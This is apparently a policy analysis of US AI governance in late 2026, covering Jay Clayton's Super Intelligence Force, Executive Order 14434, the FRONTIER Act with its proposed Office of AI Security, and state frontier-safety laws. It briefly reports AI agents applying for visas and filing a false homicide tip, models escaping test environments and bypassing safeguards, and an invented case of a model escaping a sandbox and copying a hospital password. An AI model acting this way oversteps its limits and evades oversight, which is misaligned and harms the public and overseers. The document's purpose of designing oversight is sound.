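| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Helped handle the release of Mythos | Co-leader of the group on the accord |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering | Former Uber executive; led the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic | Vice chair |

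Curi expected financial conflicts to push Trump towards people already in government. Conflict-of-interest rules had caused Sacks a lot of trouble, and they would apply to any successor with investments in technology companies. They could rule out anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies were preparing to go public and a recruit might have had to give up a valuable stake first. This makes it harder for the government to recruit the experts it needs, since many of the people who understand frontier models best own part of a company that builds them.

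Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was briefly the favourite, but Trump said Bessent didn't want the job, according to *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026). The plan had made no concrete progress by the morning of 29 September.

Later that day, Axios asked Trump whom he wanted, and he said he had somebody in mind (Curi, 2026, *Trump warms to Jay Clayton as AI czar*). When Axios mentioned Clayton, Trump called him "a good man" and added, "That's a good idea." Trump announced the appointment on Sunday 4 October.

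Clayton and all three vice chairs already worked for the government, as Curi had predicted. But it's hard to tell how much investments influenced the choice, because Clayton had also served in Trump's first administration, and Trump may simply have wanted someone he knew.

### The charter and the people

In his post, Trump told the task force to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, it will also coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

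FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is the third vice chair, alongside Kupor and Michael. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the rest of the charter from press reports. The members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. The task force submits its findings to Trump and the White House chief of staff, now Stephen Miller.

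The charter calls for a report within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It also proposes examining whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement could change oversight substantially, because companies disclosed several 2026 incidents weeks or months late.

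The report's deadline depends on when the 120 days began. Counting from Trump's announcement, it is due on 1 February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) instead counts from the task force's first official meeting on 15 October, when it adopted its charter, which would make the report due on 12 February. Either date falls after Democrats take control of Congress, so any recommendation for a new law would need their support.

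At the first meeting, the leaders divided up the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists the main assignments:

- Clayton and Cairncross: putting the White House accord into practice.
- Michael: reporting of incidents and the government's response.
- Kupor: critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.
- Ferguson: law enforcement and responsibility.
- Sacks: a study of AI risks.

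The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, will produce the risk study. Gold reports that the study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". These are sensible subjects, but the council is a questionable choice to study them. Some council members lead companies that profit from AI, and Sacks helped stop the May draft order on testing. The council knows the industry well, but a finding that the risks are small would be more convincing from people with less at stake.

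Kupor's assignment is also surprising, because the Office of Personnel Management deals with the federal workforce. The government already has a cybersecurity agency, CISA, that helps companies protect critical infrastructure. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that the administration had left CISA out of its public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA could still contribute through its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, which the task force plans to work with.

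The task force has no publicly known budget or staff of its own. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Ferguson therefore has more direct power over AI companies than Clayton. Michael and Hegseth have influence through the Pentagon's contracts. Clayton largely controls the intelligence budget, but unlike the drug czar, who reviews other departments' drug control budgets, he has no formal role in reviewing what they spend on AI.

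### Executive Order 14434

Five days before he announced the task force, Trump signed the order its name comes from, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) identifies the order as Executive Order 14434. The order does not create or mention the task force.

The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants. Laws that use the old term stay as they are, because only Congress can amend them.

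The order borrows the definition of AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. An email spam filter could therefore count as "super intelligence". Researchers usually reserve that word for AI that is far better than people at almost everything, so the official usage could confuse people about which systems a policy is meant for.

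The order binds federal officials, but it puts no duty on AI companies, gives agencies no new power over them and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

A provision on defining super intelligence could eventually matter more. It gave Trump's science adviser until 28 November to send him proposed legislation containing a definition, with an assessment of whether that definition should change or replace the existing definition of AI. A statute's definitions help determine which systems it covers. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with a term limited to the most advanced models, for example, some existing laws might no longer apply to simpler systems. The proposal would have no such effect unless Congress passed it.

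In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that SEC staff could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, with a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could also argue in court that the requirement violated their freedom of speech.

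### Whether an intelligence chief should lead AI policy

Clayton is a lawyer with no background in AI research or the technology business. He spent more than two decades at the firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped set up its cybersecurity practice, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and later became the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, where his office handled cases involving espionage and threats to critical infrastructure. He became director of national intelligence on 3 August 2026.

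One advantage of choosing Clayton is his access to secret evidence. He oversees 18 intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which has the lead role under the June testing order. He can ask the agencies to find out whether China is stealing model weights or how foreign hackers are using American models. A civilian czar with a security clearance could read much of the same material, but would have less influence over what the agencies look for.

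Clayton seems to regard AI mainly as a security problem. He told senators at his confirmation hearing in July that AI was both an opportunity and a threat, and that when something is both, "you better get your arms around it". In September he called it a "national security issue" on CNBC and rejected a pause in development, arguing that other countries would continue.

His rank should help too, since Clayton, unlike Sacks, has a Cabinet-level post and a large staff. He is also easier for Congress to question. The Senate confirmed him, though for a different job, and intelligence directors regularly testify to its committees. But Clayton can't give orders to another department, so he would still need Trump's help if, for example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed with him about export controls.

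Clayton's time at the SEC is probably the most relevant part of his career, because it gave him experience supervising powerful companies that know more about their business than the government does. Financial Express, citing his official biography, reports that under him the agency brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and won more than $10 billion in penalties and repayments of illegal profits. These figures don't show whether he chose the right cases.

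He has drawn on that experience to explain his plans for AI. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, he said he expected oversight to develop through discussion, and he pointed to the risk models the financial industry developed with the SEC and the Federal Reserve. The News International reports that he also said the task force would review current law and consider what Congress might do.

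The comparison with finance supports stronger oversight than the task force can provide. Banks discuss their risk models with the Federal Reserve partly because it can inspect banks and order them to change. In 2004, the SEC began a voluntary program to supervise the largest investment banks. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, ended it during the 2008 financial crisis and concluded that voluntary regulation did not work. The accord and the June testing order both depend on companies' consent, so Clayton's approach might work better if Congress gave an agency the power to inspect frontier developers and order them to change.

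Secrecy is a serious disadvantage of having an intelligence chief in charge. Intelligence agencies have to protect their sources and methods, so they often announce conclusions without the evidence. If test results are classified, outside researchers can't check a claim about a model's abilities, and a company can't easily challenge it. The government already had this problem in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models without publishing its reasons. Clayton could reduce the problem by leaving most testing to a civilian office and asking that office to publish what it safely can.

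The law also limits what intelligence agencies can do at home. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any police or subpoena powers. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, restricts what the agencies may collect about "United States persons", a term that includes most companies incorporated in the country. The agencies can accept an incident report that OpenAI sends them voluntarily, but Clayton couldn't simply tell them to spy on the company to find out what it had left out.

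These limits protect the public as well as the companies. Frontier developers hold vast numbers of private conversations, and some users would object to an intelligence chief having any role in supervising the firms that store them. Reports could go to a civilian agency first, with personal details removed, but the task force has given the design of the reporting system to Michael, the Pentagon official who led the department's fight with Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore hesitate to tell the government more than it has to.

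Clayton also had a full-time job already. The law that created his intelligence post forbids him to run the CIA or another intelligence agency at the same time, but it doesn't stop him from leading a task force. The three vice chairs have demanding jobs as well. This arrangement avoids the financial problems of a part-time czar from industry, but none of the task force's leaders works only on AI. An intelligence crisis could easily occupy Clayton in the weeks before the report is due.

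Any chair of this task force would face the last difficulty. Trump wants the task force to keep America ahead in AI and also to protect Americans, and these aims can conflict when a safety measure would delay a release. Clayton argues that falling behind is itself dangerous because it would leave America more exposed to its adversaries. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Journal. That is a fair point about rivals such as China, but it gives the task force a reason to object to almost any delay.

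Congress once dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Critics persuaded Congress that the promotion was weakening the regulation, and in 1974 it abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The danger is smaller with the task force because it is only an advisory group, but the danger would grow if its report became the basis for a permanent office with the same two aims.

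Clayton looks like a good choice for dealing with foreign theft and state-backed hacking. He is less suited to supervising American companies' everyday safety work, where he has no authority of his own and public evidence matters more.

### The first two months

In its first public statement to developers, the task force responded to an incident at Anthropic. According to Lau and colleagues, the company disclosed on 9 October that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. The task force's four leaders warned that "delayed notification" and failing to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

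The warning came without any announced rule on how quickly a company must report. The first meeting, later that week, didn't cover new laws or rules either. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes a plan for "early warnings and systemized notifications" from developers about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A common system could make prompt reporting easier for companies that want to cooperate, but others could still wait unless a state law or a contract required a report.

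The day after the meeting, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), an NSA centre and CISA published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents while developers train and test AI agents. They advised developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this advice is practical. CISA's involvement suggests that it was still contributing to AI security, despite its absence from the task force's public plans.

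Two senators had already asked for something more ambitious in a letter to Clayton and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. They were Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity. The Commerce Committee published the letter's main points on 13 October in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

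Cantwell and Rounds noted that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards or behaved in other unexpected ways. Many of these incidents may turn out to be minor, but sorting through so many takes skilled people. The senators asked for a national effort on standards, testing, auditing and the use of AI for defence. In particular, they wanted:

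- faster work by CAISSI and its parent agency on standards for the safety and security of advanced AI;
- enough money and technical expertise for CAISSI to keep up with frontier models;
- the capacity for CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to test models independently for serious national security risks;
- testing by qualified outside organisations to supplement the government's own.

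The senators were asking for the technical staff that the task force lacks. Clayton can recommend more money for CAISI, but Congress would have to provide it and the Commerce Department would have to hire the staff.

The task force met again on 12 November. Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

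Congress has already given companies some of that protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act shields certain defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping and surveillance laws. But it was due to expire in December 2026, and only Congress could extend it. If it lapsed, companies' lawyers might advise them to share less, whatever reporting system Michael designed.

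CNA reports that at the 3 December meeting on the accord, the companies also agreed to announce by the end of the year how they plan to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Officials repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This could reassure banks and other businesses that depend on encryption, but if the assessment relies on classified work, outsiders will have to take much of it on trust.

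Before Trump chose Clayton, Gold (2026) described the plan for a czar in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems* as an attempt to repair the industry's bad publicity, and saw little reason to think it would change the debate. According to Hindustan Times, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, similarly questioned whether the task force would produce real protections or just public relations. The deadlines agreed in December are some evidence that the task force is more than public relations, although the companies can miss them without a penalty.

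Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and events so far have supported her. The charter set up the task force for only 120 days, and within six weeks of the first meeting Trump had replaced both the chief of staff who was to receive its findings and the official who shared responsibility with Clayton for the accord. Trump could extend the task force after February, but he or a later president could close it without asking Congress.

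## The FRONTIER Act and a proposed Office of AI Security

Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wants Congress to authorise a lasting strategy, has been working on a law to supervise frontier developers since before the Super Intelligence Force existed. She began it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer. Their proposal was released as a discussion draft in June 2026 and became a bill in July. Trahan released revisions on 19 November, but Obernolte has not joined her in them.

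All three would require frontier developers to tell the federal government about serious incidents, and penalise those that don't. They differ mainly in who supervises the companies and what happens to state laws.

### From the June draft to the November revisions

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, was 269 pages long and also dealt with workforce training, fraud and cybersecurity. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, objected to its limits on state laws. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

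Saxena reports that the draft was split up because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; "large" and "very large" developers have extra duties |
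| Safety framework | Developer publishes one | Large developers publish one, follow it and meet federal minimum requirements |
| Outside checks | Audits twice a year | Yearly audit for large developers; ongoing assessment for very large ones |
| Incident reports | Critical incidents, to federal regulators | Within 72 hours to the Commerce Department; within 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk |
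| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same for most duties; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Agency | Writes CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, into law | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| State law | Blocks laws on developing AI models for three years | Blocks laws on three subjects, with no end date |

The November revisions would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one and, according to Lau and colleagues, widen incident reporting. Developers would face extra disclosures and audits if their AI does much of the work of building its own successors, a process known as "recursive self-improvement". The revisions would give supervision to an Office of AI Security with stronger powers than the under secretary in the July bill. Trahan released these changes as a section-by-section summary. Broadband Breakfast's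 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text had not appeared by 29 November, so important details could still change.

### How the July bill would work

Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents and publish information about each new model at release. Large developers would also need a safety framework, a document explaining how the company identifies severe risks, decides whether to release or use a model, and protects model weights. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days, which would make it harder for a company to comply by publishing a vague plan and following it.

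The bill also covers models that the public never sees. Large developers would normally send the under secretary a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 began in companies' tests.

Large developers could not build or run a frontier model without filing a yearly statement naming their main owners and contacts. This is registration rather than licensing, because nobody has to approve the model. A developer that failed to file could owe $10,000 a day.

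The bill has two kinds of outside check:

- A yearly audit finds out whether a large developer has followed its own framework.
- An "independent verification organisation", licensed by the under secretary, judges whether a very large developer's framework and precautions are good enough. It reports at least every six months.

Suppose a framework promises one day of testing whether a model can help with biological weapons. An auditor would confirm that the day of testing took place, while a verifier would have to decide whether one day was enough.

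The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable danger of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The standard is sensible, but nobody has a reliable way to apply it, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the chance of an event that has never happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a related problem with a proposed federal framework, which relied on evaluation methods and a system of certified assessors that did not yet exist.

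The verifiers also have a conflict of interest, since each developer hires its own. The bill would make them disclose their funding and let the under secretary revoke their licences. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had checked turned out to be unsafe, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all claims by people harmed by a model, so the threat of losing a licence would have to be their main incentive to check models carefully.

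A bigger weakness is what happens after a verifier finds a problem:

1. The verifier sends its report, with recommended corrections, to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of getting the original report, the developer sends the under secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion.

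These steps don't clearly require the developer to make the corrections. The attorney general could go to court if the developer had broken its own framework, and the commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Many problems would meet neither condition. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

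### The Office of AI Security

The proposed Office of AI Security is partly an answer to that problem. It would be in the Commerce Department, under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. The office could issue corrective orders and assign evaluators to developers.

For example, the office might order a developer to disconnect its test environment from the internet before its next hacking test. The government had no comparable power in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic. If officials could order smaller changes, they would be less tempted to take such a drastic step. But they would also become involved in engineering decisions, so the office would need people who know whether a fix will work. The final text would also need to specify what evidence an order requires and how a company can appeal.

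Assigning evaluators would deal with the conflict of interest in the July bill. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. An evaluator that doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract has less reason to be lenient. But officials could misuse this power, for instance by sending a lenient evaluator to a company the president likes. Random assignment from a list of qualified evaluators would reduce this risk.

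The office would probably need CAISI's help, because CAISI already tests models for the same department. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The commerce secretary would have appointed CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, which now has its own bill.

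The two bills would fit together awkwardly. CAISI's bill limits the use of developers' information for regulation, so the Office of AI Security might have to rediscover a dangerous flaw that CAISI had already found. This separation could be worthwhile if it keeps companies willing to show CAISI their unreleased models, but two teams of testers would also be competing for the same few experts.

### An assistant secretary and a czar

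The assistant secretary would have much more power over companies than a White House czar, though much less access to the president. As White House AI czar, David Sacks could argue for chip sales in the Oval Office but had no authority to order a developer to fix anything. A law could give an assistant secretary that authority, and the developer would know which official had made the decision.

The office would also be harder to abolish than the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump could close at any time, because only Congress could abolish an office it had created by law. But Congress could not guarantee that the office would be active. A president could leave the top job empty, name an acting official or choose someone who opposed using the office's powers. The commerce secretary, who is responsible for promoting American business, would also outrank the assistant secretary.

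Senate confirmation is a change from the July bill, which has the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, although an under secretary normally ranks above an assistant secretary. That would let the department fill the job quickly, but senators would have no chance to question the person writing the rules. The July bill also leaves emergency orders to the commerce secretary, who must consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice.

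Neither post would replace a coordinator. An assistant secretary of commerce couldn't settle a dispute between the Treasury and the Pentagon, or tell the NSA which models to examine. The government might sensibly have both a White House coordinator to deal with other departments and an assistant secretary to deal with developers.

### A near miss at a developer

An invented case shows how much the details matter. A very large developer is using an unreleased model to rewrite the training code for the model's successor. One night the model gets out of its test environment and copies a password for a hospital group's computer system. An engineer notices at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and shuts the model down before it uses the password, and nobody is hurt.

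Under the July bill, the company must first decide whether this was a "critical safety incident". Nobody stole or altered the model's weights, nobody suffered harm, and the model did not deceive its developer. That leaves "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. The company's lawyers could argue that the engineer stopped the model, so the company never lost control. A regulator could answer that the model had been outside its test environment all night.

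If the company accepts that it lost control, it must report to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe so. If the engineer realised at once, the deadline would be 9 a.m. on Friday. State attorneys general who have signed up to receive reports would also get a copy. The requirement to report to law enforcement within 24 hours would probably not apply, since the danger to patients had passed.

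If the company decided that it had kept control, it wouldn't have to file an incident report. The under secretary might learn about the escape from the company's next quarterly summary or from its verifier. A verifier that decided its earlier approval was no longer valid would have seven days to file a supplementary report.

The under secretary could order an extra assessment, but could not simply tell the company to repair its test environment. The commerce secretary could suspend the model only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a finding would be hard to justify once the engineer had shut the model down and the hospital group had changed its password.

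The November revisions would make this case easier for the government. Wider incident reporting should make it harder for the company to avoid reporting, especially if the final text covers near misses. The company would probably still have until Friday morning if the 72-hour deadline stays, but it would report to the Office of AI Security. The assistant secretary could order it to seal the test environment and assign an evaluator to check the repair. The new rules on self-improvement could also apply, because the model was helping to build its successor.

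Near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, and aviation regulators have collected reports of them for decades. But too broad a definition could bring the office more reports than it can review. Companies and researchers were already sorting through tens of thousands of incidents in October, according to a count that Senators Cantwell and Rounds cited. A good rule might require quick reports only when a model accesses a system without permission, and a monthly summary of everything else.

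### State laws and the December 2025 order

California, New York and Illinois have the main state laws on frontier safety. All three are similar to parts of the FRONTIER Act.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers above its $500 million revenue threshold to publish a safety framework. The deadline for most incident reports is 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also uses a $500 million revenue threshold and requires a published framework, but the reporting deadline is 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
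- Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The Trump administration has tried to stop state AI laws, first by asking Congress to block them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of the federal money for expanding internet access, Broadband Breakfast reports.

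It has also lobbied state legislators. In February 2026 a White House office called a Utah bill on frontier AI "unfixable". The bill, by Republican Doug Fiefia, had passed a House committee without opposition, but it then died in the Utah Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary a few months later.

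Unlike the order, a statute can override state laws directly, and each version of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal would do so differently. For three years, the June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these would have included a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data.

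The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still pass general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets. However, a state might argue that an obligation already in force isn't "new." State attorneys general could help enforce the bill by suing for federal penalties.

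The July bill could also take away California's power to enforce its rules months before federal ones replaced them. Its limits on state law would apply as soon as it became law, but large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit, and the government would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. The Institute for Security and Technology warned more generally against overriding state laws before their federal replacements exist. Congress could easily prevent this gap by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal duty begins.

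### One national rule or a federal minimum

The best argument for a single national rule is that a developer can't easily train a different model for each state. The strictest large state may therefore set policy for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. National security and trade with China are also federal responsibilities. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, argued that fifty sets of laws would slow American companies without doing much for consumers.

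The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The association also counted 131 state AI laws passed in 2025, but only a few concern frontier safety, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate the use of AI. The estimate therefore provides very little evidence about this bill.

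Supporters of a federal minimum, or "floor", think states should be able to go further than Congress. Congress has been slow to act on AI, and a law passed in 2027 could look out of date a year later. States can respond to new dangers sooner, and their experiments give Congress something to copy. States have also been fairly cautious so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that reflect what companies already do became law.

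The June draft's ban drew opposition even from people who liked the rest of the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping limits on state law would make it do more harm than good. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the ban to challenge other state laws in court.

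Lieu's position shows some common ground between the two camps. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he accepts that federal rules can displace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but would reject a law that stopped states from going further. Trahan's November revisions similarly override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one.

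Judges would have to decide which law is more protective, and the answer may not be clear. For example, the federal law might require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, while a state requires one within 48 hours but only if someone is injured. The state's deadline is stricter, but its law covers fewer incidents. A developer might have to follow both laws until a court decided, which is the confusion that supporters of a national rule want to avoid.

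For the duties in the FRONTIER Act, a federal floor still seems better than a single national standard. Sending a second copy of an incident report costs a company with billions in revenue very little, and an audit that satisfies the strictest state should usually satisfy the others. The case for a single standard is much stronger for requirements that would change how a developer trains a model or delay its release. Congress could set a single standard for those requirements and a floor for reports and audits.

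### The SAFE AI Act and Obernolte's position

Other House members also want a floor. On the day Trahan released her revisions, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act.

The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more openness from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it would bring in outsiders to check companies' work and leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

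These plans overlap so much with Trahan's that the sponsors could probably combine them. The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage, since its sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. But it has a Republican backer who accepts stricter state laws, and Trahan's revisions had no such backer at the end of November.

According to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not signed on to the revisions by then, and Trahan might go ahead without him. His reasons are not public, but he has consistently wanted one national standard, and a federal floor that states could exceed would give up much of that uniformity. When he introduced the July bill, his office promised that it would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

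Trahan will need Obernolte less in the House once Democrats take control in January, when she would have to reintroduce the bill anyway. She would still need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so Trump may find it hard to accept a bill that keeps stricter state laws. Dropping the protection for those laws could win Trump over but lose Democrats such as Lieu, who was just elected to the party's fourth-highest post in the House.

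## Proposals for a power to block dangerous models

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Other lawmakers, several advocacy groups and Anthropic also want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. So does the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders whose plans Lau and colleagues describe. But the proposals differ over who would decide, how much that person would have to prove, and whether the model could stay on the market during the dispute.

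### Earlier proposals for a licensing agency

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Two years later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

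In September 2023, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri, proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies building advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The proposal was a one-page outline that didn't specify how dangerous a model had to be before the body could refuse a licence.

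Later proposals relied more on existing departments. In 2024 four senators from both parties suggested that "an agency or federal coordinating body" should oversee safeguards for the largest models (Senator Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). When the group turned this into a bill, it chose a review office inside the Commerce Department (Senator Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). Hawley and Blumenthal also dropped the independent body from their next bill and gave the work to the Energy Department.

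### What the current proposals would allow

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department, indirectly | The developer stayed out of the testing programme or withheld materials | No special appeal in the bill |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The federal government, with details unsettled | The model is unsafe | The company could challenge the block |
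| Warner's Secure AI Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Cantwell's framework | Auditors, if Congress made a passed audit a condition of release | The developer has not met federal safeguards | Unsettled |
| Anthropic's October draft | The government, with a judge's approval | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A judge would have to approve the block first |

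The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and give the Energy Department what it needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. Releasing a model without complying would be illegal and carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

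The bill does not require a model to pass any test, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the department reported that it was dangerous. Hawley told Raw Story that the bill was "pretty modest" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). The department could still cause long delays, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and officials could keep asking for more material.

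The programme could also lead to stronger rules. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The department would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they wrote "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

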